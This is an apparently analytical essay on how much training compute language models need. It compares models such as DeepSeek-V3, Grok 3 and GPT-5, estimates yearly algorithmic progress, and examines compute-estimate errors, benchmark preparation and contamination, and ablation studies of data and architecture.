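*Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, also reports only a small difference on HellaSwag between the largest Gopher and OpenAI's GPT-3, which was scored the same way and used somewhat less compute (3.1 × 10^23 FLOP against about 5 × 10^23). Gopher looks ordinary in this comparison, so the tenfold figure is probably too high and is weak evidence for any particular cause.

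### Llama and Grok against DeepSeek

Newer models are better compared on a broad index than on a single benchmark. The table below combines scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with estimates of training compute, mostly from Epoch AI. The compute figure for Grok 3 comes from the formula Epoch AI used for Grok 4, and the figure for GPT-4.5 is ten times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

| Model | Date | Compute (FLOP) | Index score (interval) | Reasoning model |
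|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 125.3 (112–128) | no |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 127.7 (115–131) | no |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 129.3 (120–132) | no |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 (135–141) | yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 2 × 10^26 | 137.2 (131–139) | no |
| DeepSeek-V3 (updated) | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 136.5 (132–139) | no |
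| Grok 3 | April 2025 | about 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 (134–141) | no |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147.4 (145–150) | yes |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 140.4 (136–142) | no |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | yes |

Converting index points into compute requires an estimate of how many points a given increase in compute adds. Within three generations of Meta's Llama models, Ho and colleagues found that ten times the compute added about 0.39 units on the original version of this scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on that version and 20 points apart on the index, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 index points. Separate estimates for the three Llama generations range from 7 to 11 points.

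DeepSeek-V3 used about an eleventh of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and scored 8.8 points higher. Llama would have needed about nine times as much compute to close that gap, so the total difference in efficiency is about 100x. The factor of 11 doesn't depend on the slope used for how scores rise with compute, but the factor of nine does, and with the other slopes the total could be from 70x to 240x.

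Some of this gap arises because Llama 3.1 405B is weak for the compute it used. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released two months later, matched or slightly exceeded its score with a fifth of the compute. The intervals for the two scores overlap almost completely, so they are not clear evidence that Qwen2.5-72B is better.

xAI's Grok 3 makes a starker contrast with DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI dates the two versions in the table about two weeks apart, and neither is a reasoning model. Grok 3 scored about 2 points more and used about 100 times the compute. Allowing for the higher score, DeepSeek-V3 was about 60 times as efficient. The compute figure for Grok 3 is an outside estimate, but it would have to be far too high to remove a gap of this size. The count for DeepSeek-V3 could also be too flattering. If DeepSeek trained it partly on text written by other models, the compute that produced that text is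 missing.

### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

GPT-5 scores 12.8 points higher on the index than GPT-4.5. OpenAI trained both models, so a difference between developers can't explain the gap. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train, although each earlier GPT generation had taken about 100 times more than the one before it.

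Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was trained with between 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4.5 used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so GPT-5 used between a tenth as much compute and about the same amount, with a central estimate of about a third. GPT-5 also scored higher, by a margin equivalent to about a 25-fold increase in training compute. Combining the central estimate with that margin makes GPT-5 roughly 80 times as compute-efficient as GPT-4.5, which was released five months earlier.

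GPT-4.5 doesn't seem to have been a failed training run. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models to predict what a model trained with ten times GPT-4's compute should achieve, and found GPT-4.5 on or above the trend. This is a fairly easy test, given how quickly other developers overtook the largest Llama. Mertens and colleagues also used a compute estimate for GPT-4.5 about 19 times as high as tmychow's, which would help to explain why the model fell below their line for OpenAI.

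According to Epoch AI, the difference comes mainly from reasoning training, which OpenAI applied heavily to a smaller base model. Training a model as large as GPT-4.5 in the same way would have taken more experiments and more time than OpenAI had while its rivals were ahead in coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch AI analyst Josh You, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

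This comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A developer that uses more compute on experiments to find better training methods can use less in the final run, and the usual compute figure counts only the final run.

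GPT-5 and Grok 4, released a month apart, are both reasoning models, so reasoning training explains much less of the gap between them. By the estimates in the table, GPT-5 used about an eighth as much compute as Grok 4 and scored 2.6 points higher, which makes it about 14 times as efficient.

### How much is release date?

Alibaba's Qwen2-72B and Moonshot's Kimi K2 make an unusually good comparison because each was trained with about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP and neither is a reasoning model. Kimi K2 came out 13 months later and scores 15 points higher, a gap equivalent to about 40 times more compute. A comparison that ignored release dates would show only a large difference in capability at equal compute.

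Alibaba trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of what it had used for Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months earlier, and the newer model does better on most tests. The newer model also reasons before answering, and it produced about seven times as many tokens on one set of tests. Longer answers can't fully explain this result, though, because the two base models also have similar scores.

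Researchers have tried to turn such cases into a yearly rate. The most direct method fixes a score and follows the least compute that reaches it:

1. List every model that reaches the score, in order of release.
2. Keep each model that used less compute than all the earlier ones.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date.

The slope of this line, with its sign reversed, is the number of orders of magnitude saved per year.

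Ho and colleagues treat this as a check and prefer an indirect method. They write a model's capability as

capability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where k is the gain from compute within one model family and b measures how good the training recipe is. They estimate k from the three Llama generations, work out b for every other model, and see how fast b rises. It rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, and k averaged 0.168, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Dividing by k causes the same trouble as dividing by the log-odds slope did earlier. The k from Llama 2 gives 4x a year and the k from Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and each of these slopes comes from only four models.

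The table shows the main estimates in orders of magnitude and the difference they imply between two models trained with equal compute and released 18 months apart.

| Estimate | Factor per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Factor over 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3x (2–5x) | 0.45 (0.3–0.7) | 5x (2–12x) |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6x (1–50x) | 0.78 (0–1.7) | 15x (1–350x) |
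| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9x (3–40x) | 0.95 (0.5–1.6) | 27x (5–250x) |
| Ho and colleagues, least compute for a fixed score | 10x (2–400x) | 1.0 (0.3–2.6) | 32x (3–8,000x) |
| Least compute for a fixed score, 2023–2025 | 16–60x | 1.2–1.8 | 64–465x |

The first row comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models, which found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. The study leaves out post-training and ends before reasoning models appeared. The last row uses Epoch AI's compute estimates and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The lower figure in that row is the median over different score levels, and the upper figure is a weighted average that depends partly on judgement.

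The eight months between Llama 3.1 405B and the updated DeepSeek-V3 explain about 3x of their 100x gap at a rate of 6x a year, or about 15x at 60x a year. Release date explains almost none of the gap between Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

Differences in release date also widen the spread across a whole sample. If models of equal compute are released evenly over 18 months while efficiency improves 6x a year, the dates alone add a standard deviation of 1.17 / √12 = 0.34 orders of magnitude. Combined with the standard deviation of 0.78 among models from the same period, this gives 0.85 and raises the ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles from about 100x to 150x. If efficiency improved 60x a year, the ratio would be about 640x. The slower rate is more plausible for ordinary models, because the high estimates are based on record-setting models. The 7.5x of shared progress in the regression by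 Mertens and colleagues averages 2.7x a year.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

The yearly estimates partly measure different things. Catching up means using less compute to reach a capability that some model already has. Advancing the frontier through better methods means making a model more capable than any before it, without extra compute. A fall in the compute needed to reach last year's best score measures catching up.

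Matching an existing model's capability is probably easier than reaching it first. Later developers know the goal is reachable, can learn from any methods the first developer published, and may be able to train on the first model's outputs. The first model to reach a score may also have used more compute than it needed, in which case a later model's lower compute use would reflect that inefficiency more than progress.

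Contrary to one objection, the 16–60x estimate is not mainly the result of including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Without them, the median stays at 16x and the weighted average falls from about 60x to 44x. However, the average falling by about a quarter when two models are removed suggests that it is based on little data.

The estimates of improvement at individual score levels are more worrying, ranging from about 2x to 30,000x a year. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45 on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute, but training methods did not improve tenfold in that week. When the sample also includes Grok 4 and other models with less certain compute figures, the estimate at one score level exceeds 10^16x a year. Ho and colleagues warn of the same problem with GPT-5 and Grok 4. They estimate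 that the two models' compute differed by about 5x, and a fivefold saving in one month, extended over a year, would be 5^12, or about 240 million.

Errors in the compute figures also bias these estimates, because the method keeps whichever model seems to have used the least compute. A figure that is ten times too low can set the record, while one that is ten times too high usually has no effect. Newer models may also be better prepared for the benchmarks. A rate of around 10x a year fits most of the recent evidence on catching up, but 3x and 30x are both hard to rule out.

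A forecast could in principle test this. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. The critic who had raised the objection about Llama and Grok predicted that within a year some model would reach 65 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 13 times less, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. The analyst behind the 16–60x estimate predicted 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20 times less. Their forecasts were fairly close, although they disagreed much more about the method.

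The date has passed, but the forecast appears to be unresolved because Artificial Analysis has since revised its index. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026) lists the two leading models of early September 2026 at 53, below what DeepSeek's model had scored a year earlier on the old version. Checking the forecast would require a small recent model with a known compute figure and a score on the old version.

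### Missing compute figures for 2026

All these comparisons increasingly lack compute figures for closed models. Among 2025 models, Epoch AI gives no figure for o3 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, and notes only that Claude Opus 4.5 very likely used more than 10^25 FLOP. There appears to be no public estimate for any closed frontier model released in 2026.

Without training compute figures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether a new model scores higher because its developer used more compute or because it used compute better. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but outsiders still can't check the prediction.

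Missing compute figures also distort the estimates for older models. OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but it has no compute figure, so Grok 3 counts as the first model to reach that level and the later reductions in compute look larger. Researchers can still use open models with published parameter and token counts to measure how quickly others catch up, but not how far apart the leading companies' newest models are at equal compute.

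## Measurement error and preparation for the benchmark

When a developer keeps a model's training compute secret, researchers have to leave the model out or estimate the compute. An estimate ten times too high makes the model look ten times less efficient than it is. Test scores can also be misleading, because one developer may have trained its model on thousands of questions like those in the test while another did not. Both problems mostly widen the measured spread, so part of the 41x spread that Mertens and colleagues found between models from the same developer probably doesn't reflect a difference in general capability.

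### Errors in the compute figures

Random errors in compute flatten the fitted line between score and log compute. Some models sit at the high-compute end of the plot only because someone overestimated their compute. They score like the smaller models they really are, which pulls that end of the line down. At the other end, models with underestimated compute score better than their neighbours and pull the line up. If V is the variance of true log compute and E is the variance of the errors, the fitted slope is on average

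fitted slope = λ × true slope, where λ = V / (V + E).

A score gap d converts to a compute factor of 10^(d/b), where b is the slope of score against log10 compute. If the estimated slope is λ times the true slope, the estimated compute factor is the true factor raised to the power 1/λ. At λ = 0.8, a true factor of 10x is estimated as 18x.

The errors also add scatter, since a model entered with too much compute falls below the line. With both effects, the measured spread S is related to the true spread s (both standard deviations in orders of magnitude) by

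S² = s²/λ² + E/λ.

In the 809-model dataset, the 95th percentile of compute is 1,321 times the 5th, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.95 orders of magnitude. The table shows what true spread would produce a measured spread of 41x, given that standard deviation.

| Typical error in a compute figure | Share of the true slope that survives | True spread behind a measured 41x |
|---|---|---|
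| about 1.4x | 98% | 34x |
| 90% interval of ±3x | 91% | 19x |
| 90% interval of ±10x | 59% | none: the errors alone would produce over 100x |

The first row probably fits most of the dataset best, because developers of open models usually publish parameter and token counts. The true corrections are somewhat larger than the table shows, because the regression compares models from the same developer and period, which vary less in compute. Still, random errors in the compute estimates probably explain only a modest part of the 41x.

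Errors in recorded compute could matter more among the 61 larger models from major developers, where the slope is 0.47 instead of 0.79. They would have to make up about 40% of the variation in recorded compute to cause the whole drop. At most 16 of the 61 figures are third-party estimates from LifeArchitect.AI, so those estimates would have to be very wrong.

At least one of the compute estimates may be wrong. Mertens and colleagues list GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27. That is about eight times the largest estimate Epoch AI had published for any model as of September 2025 (about 5 × 10^26, for Grok 4), and about 20 times the 2 × 10^26 used for GPT-4.5 in the direct comparisons above.

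Only OpenAI knows how much compute GPT-4.5 used, but if the lower figure is right, the model is 20 times as efficient as it appears in the regression. At the full-sample slope, correcting its compute would raise its model effect by about 1.0 in log-odds. It trails Llama 2 70B by 1.3, so its apparent inefficiency may come mainly from the compute estimate.

An error shared by all of one developer's models doesn't change the slope, because the regression gives each developer its own term, which absorbs the error. If every compute figure for OpenAI were eight times too high, OpenAI would look eight times less efficient than it is, but the spread among its models would stay the same.

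Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 third-party estimates, leaving 793 models. DeepSeek-V3 replaced GPT-4.5 as the best model of the last period, and compute's contribution to progress since Llama 2 70B fell from 2.9 to 1.5 in log-odds. The compute gap between Llama 2 70B and the best model also shrank, to 1.9 orders of magnitude, so the implied slope is still about 0.8 log-odds per order of magnitude. The third-party estimates therefore do little to flatten the line for the whole sample, but this doesn't show how much they flatten it among the larger models.

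The rerun gives weaker support to another conclusion, that compute drives progress at the frontier. It uses the compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 that counts all the model's parameters. Counting only the active ones would cut compute's contribution to about 0.5, compared with a difference of 1.8 between the two models' scores. Also, the four parts of the published breakdown sum to 1.2, but the total is given as 2.5.

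### Errors in the scores

Random errors in the scores don't change the slope on average, but they widen the spread. Mertens and colleagues took results for 87 models from TIGER-Lab, the group that created MMLU-Pro, and the models' own developers reported some of those results. A developer can choose favourable test conditions for its own model, which would make the developer look more efficient than competitors whose models Hugging Face tested.

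Small errors matter most near the bottom of the scale. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing earns about 10%. After the correction for guessing, scores of 10.9% and 12.7% become 1% and 3%. The difference between them is then 1.1 in log-odds, which is equivalent to 26 times as much compute at the full-sample slope. A model could gain the original 1.8 points by handling the answer format slightly better.

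### Training on the test task

Developers often train models on material that resembles a benchmark without including any of its questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" and don't regard it as cheating. For example, Alibaba included instruction data in Qwen's pre-training, and Meta chose the mix of text for Llama 3 partly by checking how different mixes affected benchmark scores.

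Nobody outside the companies can measure how much of this preparation each model received. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead gave every model the same large amount of it and compared them again. If a model had led only because it was better prepared, its lead should disappear.

They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They split the models into older and newer groups at November 2023, because technical reports began to describe this kind of preparation around then. At equal pre-training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

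The researchers then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before retesting it on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before retesting it on GSM8K. For Llama 2 7B, three passes through the mathematics data added only about 0.03% to its training compute. The older models gained much more from the extra training, and the gap between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero.

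In a further experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used two question formats to show what the newer models had learned. In the usual version of MMLU, the model sees four lettered options and picks one. In a cloze version, it sees only the question, and the tester checks which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. They used both formats for MMLU, the science questions of ARC Challenge, and HellaSwag.

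| Benchmark | Gap in cloze format | Gap in multiple choice | Gap in multiple choice after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 7 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

On MMLU, then, the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions than older ones trained with the same compute, but it isn't clear that they had more knowledge. Skill at multiple choice can't explain Gopher's lead over Pythia on HellaSwag in the earlier comparison, because those scores came from the cloze format.

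Equal preparation also removed differences between model families. Before it, Qwen 1.5 clearly outperformed Llama 2, and every Pythia model scored no better than chance on MMLU. Afterwards, all three families showed much the same relationship between compute and score. Across the 56 models, the share of variation in MMLU scores not explained by compute and the date split fell from 5.7% to 1.1%. Given the models' sizes and token counts, the remaining scatter corresponds to a roughly 1.5–4x difference in compute between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

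That ratio isn't a corrected version of the 41x, because the 56 models are all base models, whereas the 41x comes from a harder benchmark and includes instruction-tuned versions. Preparation shared by all of a developer's models would also count towards the developer effect, and preparation that spread across the industry would count towards the 7.5x of shared progress. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report the same problem on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5, and in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, so it very likely affects all three estimates.

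One objection is that the fine-tuning may have suited the older models better. Several newer models, including Llama 3 8B, got worse when fine-tuned at the standard setting, and the researchers had to train them more gently. To test the objection on MMLU, they chose the best of five settings for each newer model and left the older models' settings unchanged. The newer models then led by only half a point.

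A harder objection is that training on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach mathematics as well as the form of the test. If so, the older models really were worse at mathematics, and the experiment shows only that the deficit took little compute to fix.

### Tests for contamination

Contamination, where a benchmark's questions end up in the training data and the model can memorise the answers, is a more serious problem. The cloze results suggest that this wasn't the main reason for the newer models' lead on MMLU. A model that had memorised the answers should do better in both formats, but the lead almost disappeared in the cloze format.

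Zhang and colleagues, who estimated the capability boundaries described earlier, tested for contamination in a newer benchmark, the 2025 edition of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Only models released after the examination in February 2025 could have trained on its questions. All the models in the test came out after MATH-500, an older set of competition problems, so any of them could have trained on that one. Zhang and colleagues used each model's MATH-500 score to predict its AIME score, then checked whether models released after the examination did better than predicted:

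log-odds(AIME) = α + β × log-odds(MATH-500) + γ × (1 if released after the examination, otherwise 0).

Contamination with AIME questions would make γ positive. Across 90 models, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15): chance alone would produce a shift at least this large, in either direction, about 15% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is no clear evidence of inflated scores but that modest contamination remains possible.

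The test also can't detect broader preparation. A developer that trains on thousands of similar competition problems may raise its scores on both benchmarks and leave γ at zero. If newer models are better at hard problems, γ could also be positive without any contamination. The result is evidence against large-scale memorisation of this one examination, but we can infer little from it about how much of the 186x spread on MATH Level 5 comes from practice.

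### One benchmark against many

Averaging over several benchmarks narrows the spread because differences in how well a model's training suits each test partly cancel out. Suppose that, among models with the same compute, general ability has a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, and suitability for each test varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard deviation on a single benchmark is then √(0.5² + 0.6²) = 0.78, a ratio of 100x between the 90th and 10th percentiles. On an average of ten benchmarks, it is √(0.5² + 0.6²/10) = 0.53, and the ratio falls to about 23x. The reduction is smaller if several benchmarks depend on the same speciality.

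The Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks without taking a plain average. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, which models each score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its steepness. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses together, choosing the values that best reproduce the whole table of scores. If nine benchmarks of equal steepness suggest a capability of 130 and a mathematics benchmark suggests 140, the model ends up near 131.

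The three main factors that Zhang and colleagues found in the leaderboard scores together explained about 95% of the variation, but only the first rose clearly with compute. Unequal preparation probably accounts for some of the variation in the other two. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applied the equal-training method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning each model separately for each benchmark. Before this training, the first factor explained 70% of the variation in scores. Afterwards it explained 86% and rose with pre-training compute, while the share explained by all the other factors fell from 30% to 14%.

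The benchmarks also agreed more about which models were better. On average, two benchmarks put about 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from about 76%. Fine-tuning doesn't seem to have created this agreement artificially, because a base model's ability to predict ordinary text before any fine-tuning was already a good predictor of its rank afterwards.

These results are better evidence of how models rank than of the size of the gaps at equal compute. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and much of the agreement may arise because the larger ones are better. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt also excluded six benchmarks where fine-tuning went wrong, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, so the method may work less well on those kinds of test.

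Developers can also train small models for a test until the models score almost as well as large ones, which flattens the line relating score to compute and so inflates compute factors. This may have happened on the first version of Hugging Face's leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues found that the capability boundary on GSM8K rose sharply between their first two periods. By the third, more compute brought little or no gain on any of the six benchmarks except MMLU. They attribute this to old or badly contaminated tests.

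### When preparation is a real skill

Correcting for a model's practice in mathematics removes a real difference in capability, because the practice makes the model better at mathematics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare preparation to the altitude training that made some runners faster at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City.

The reply works when the dangerous task requires the same skill as the benchmark. If a developer trains a model to find and exploit flaws in practice software, and the model can then do the same to real software, its high score on a hacking benchmark accurately reflects the danger, and removing the effect of preparation would hide it. The reply fails when the gain is confined to the form of the test, as it mostly was on MMLU, because being better at picking the right letter doesn't help anyone build a weapon. A developer can tell the two cases apart by changing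 the format or writing new problems and checking whether the model keeps its lead.

A low score gives little reassurance if the model hasn't been fine-tuned for the task. In experiments on older models, fine-tuning on 64,000 examples reduced the compute at which MMLU scores rose above chance from 1.3 × 10^22 to 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP, a 23-fold reduction. An evaluator who tested only the original models would have judged many of them incapable of something they could do after a little training. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can close such a gap cheaply if they have enough suitable examples. These are easy to find for school mathematics and probably for many hacking exercises, but much harder for a task like producing a new pathogen, where each worked example would require laboratory work.

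## Experiments that change data or architecture at fixed compute

Researchers can measure the effect of one training choice by training two models with the same compute that differ only in that choice. If one model scores lower, they retrain that version with more compute until it matches the other's score. Suppose a model trained on filtered web text reaches some score with 10^19 FLOP, and a model trained on unfiltered text needs 3 × 10^19 FLOP. Filtering then reduces the compute needed to reach that score by a factor of 3.

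When a researcher changes only the data or the architecture and holds everything else fixed, any gap in capability must come from that change or from chance. Studies of released models lack this control. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Whitfill that models trained with more compute also tended to use better methods, which may have inflated a well-known estimate of algorithmic progress about tenfold.

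These experiments are expensive, so researchers mostly run them on small models. One of the largest runs, in *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated training compute of Grok 4. The results also depend on tuning. Each version needs its own learning rate, which sets how much the parameters change after each batch. A researcher who tunes only the new version will exaggerate its advantage.

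### Changing the training text

Researchers have to compare training datasets by the models' benchmark scores, which are noisier than loss. Each model's loss on its own dataset isn't a fair comparison, because some text is easier to predict.

The most direct comparison of data with everything else is *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe (architecture, optimiser and settings) and one public text corpus. The recipes range from OpenAI's GPT-2 to the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest, UltraFineWeb, comes from scrapes of the whole web, and its makers filtered it with far more sophisticated methods.

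Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations with 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, and used budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP to measure how scores rose with compute. They tried several model sizes at each budget so that no combination scored poorly just because its model was the wrong size. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 corpus with the 2025 one was equivalent to a 12.0x increase in compute, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one was equivalent to a 3.7x increase.

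The Pile, which EleutherAI and Cerebras used for the models in the earlier comparison with Gopher, did much worse than OpenWebText, an older dataset. Patel and Han note that the Pile contains many medical papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code, which may help little with questions about everyday English prose. HellaSwag is one of the ten benchmarks in OLMES, so this result supports the view that training text gave Gopher much of its lead there. The support is limited because Patel and Han had to extrapolate the Pile's compute factor.

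The same example shows that a corpus's compute factor depends on the test. Training on text that makes a model worse at predicting everyday prose might make it better at a medical test, and Patel and Han expect very different factors for coding. Some of the 12x may also come from choosing text that suits the benchmarks. Makers of recent corpora train classifiers to predict which pages will improve a model's performance, and if they measure performance with benchmarks similar to those used to estimate the 12x, the text they select will suit those benchmarks.

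Older evidence gives a similar range. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the 2024 DataComp-LM project claimed a tenfold gain in efficiency for its filtered corpus, DCLM-Baseline. Most earlier web corpora in that study were within 3x of one another in efficiency, at budgets between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP. A developer who used an ordinary web corpus in 2024 could therefore have been several times less efficient than one who used the best public corpus.

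### Whether the best data at small scale stays the best

Developers usually choose their training text by testing the options on small models. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how often this leads to the right choice. They trained 1,050 models, using three random seeds for each combination of 25 corpora and 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. The corpora included C4, an early filtered web crawl; FineWeb-Edu, which favours educational pages; and DCLM-Baseline. Others were variants of these with stricter filters, mixtures in different proportions, or versions with code or Reddit posts removed.

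For each of the 300 possible pairs of the 25 corpora, Magnusson and colleagues checked whether the corpus that did better at a small size also did better at 1 billion parameters, averaged over the three seeds. Results at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better corpus for about 80% of pairs, using roughly 2% of the compute of the full-size runs. The researchers also tried eight methods that fit a curve through several small sizes and extrapolate it, but none beat ranking the corpora at a single small size for the same compute.

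A developer relying on a 150-million-parameter test would therefore choose the worse corpus in about one pair in five. Many of those mistakes probably make little difference to performance, because the pairs that are hardest to rank are those with nearly equal scores. But the curves for different corpora also crossed frequently as the models grew, although Magnusson and colleagues found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. Where the curves do cross, a compute factor measured at one model size can indicate the wrong corpus at another.

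The accuracy of the rankings also varied a lot by benchmark. Small models could rank corpora on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, with a hundred-thousandth of the compute that some other benchmarks required. On two mathematics benchmarks, their rankings were hardly better than guesses, even when the researchers scored the models by the probability they gave to the correct answer instead of by their accuracy. On two coding benchmarks, the same change raised the share of correct choices between corpora to about 80%.

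No one has run this test at the scale of a frontier model, where Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less. Poor text takes up capacity that a small model needs for good text, but a large model has room for both. A large model's developer also needs so much text that strict filtering would mean training on the same pages dozens of times. Gundlach and colleagues note that better data might instead make loss fall faster with compute, in which case its advantage would grow with scale.

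Patel and Han also left out synthetic data. Most of their corpora are different selections from the same web crawl, whereas synthetic data adds new text. For example, Moonshot used a language model to rephrase some of the knowledge and mathematics text in Kimi K2's training data. If some developers are much better than others at producing synthetic data, their training data could differ far more than public corpora do.

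### Replacing parts of the network

Modern language models are transformers, networks that can draw directly on all earlier tokens when processing each new one. Developers have changed many of the transformer's parts since Google introduced it in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues built a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, swapped one part at a time for an alternative, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

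| Part | Newer choice and older choice | Gain from the newer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Where the network rescales the numbers passing between layers | before each layer, not after | 1.87x |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters | AdamW, not SGD | 1.67x |
| How the network represents word order | rotary, not sinusoidal | 1.44x |
| Non-linear step inside each layer | SwiGLU, not GELU | 1.17x |
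| Formula for the rescaling | RMSNorm, not LayerNorm | 1.09x |
| How the learning rate falls during training | cosine or linear, not inverse square root | under 1.05x |

None of these reached 2x, and developers don't adopt them only to save compute. Some make long training runs less likely to fail, which a test on a tiny model can't show. Patel and Han similarly don't dismiss the 3.7x they found for recipes, because they think better recipes mattered mainly by making much larger training runs possible.

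Replacing the whole network had a much larger effect. Before transformers, language models were mostly LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes and fitted

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α),

where C is compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. Setting the two losses equal shows that the transformer's compute advantage grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 1.9. In the experiments it was 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 and 29x at a loss of 4.4.

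The switch from LSTMs to early transformers gave an estimated 352x efficiency gain when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. This is a long extrapolation, since the runs reached only about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 3,360x gain from all the innovations they considered, including this one. That total ranged from 485x to about 36,000x when they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction.

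*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the study of 231 models behind the eight-month halving time quoted earlier, instead found that allowing the exponents to change over time explained very little of the progress. A controlled experiment is better evidence on this point, since the 231 models differed in many other ways. When Gundlach and colleagues restored four older parts of the transformer together, the exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089, so the small improvements in the table probably don't become much more valuable with scale.

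Gundlach and colleagues also show how much a measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. When a series of modern transformers keeps the same design but uses ever more compute, its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to a slightly simpler transformer. The spread among current models depends only on how they differ from each other. Since almost all of them are transformers, the 352x difference adds practically nothing to that spread.

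### Mixture-of-experts models

The measured gain from the mixture-of-experts design is much larger. A dense model uses every parameter for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, called experts, so it can have more parameters for the same training compute.

Tian and colleagues, who develop the Ling models at the Chinese company Ant Group, trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters to measure how much more efficiently mixture-of-experts models use compute than dense ones. The advantage grew with training compute and as the models activated a smaller share of their experts. From these trends, they predicted that a model using about 3% of its experts would be more than 7 times as efficient as a dense one at 10^22 FLOP.

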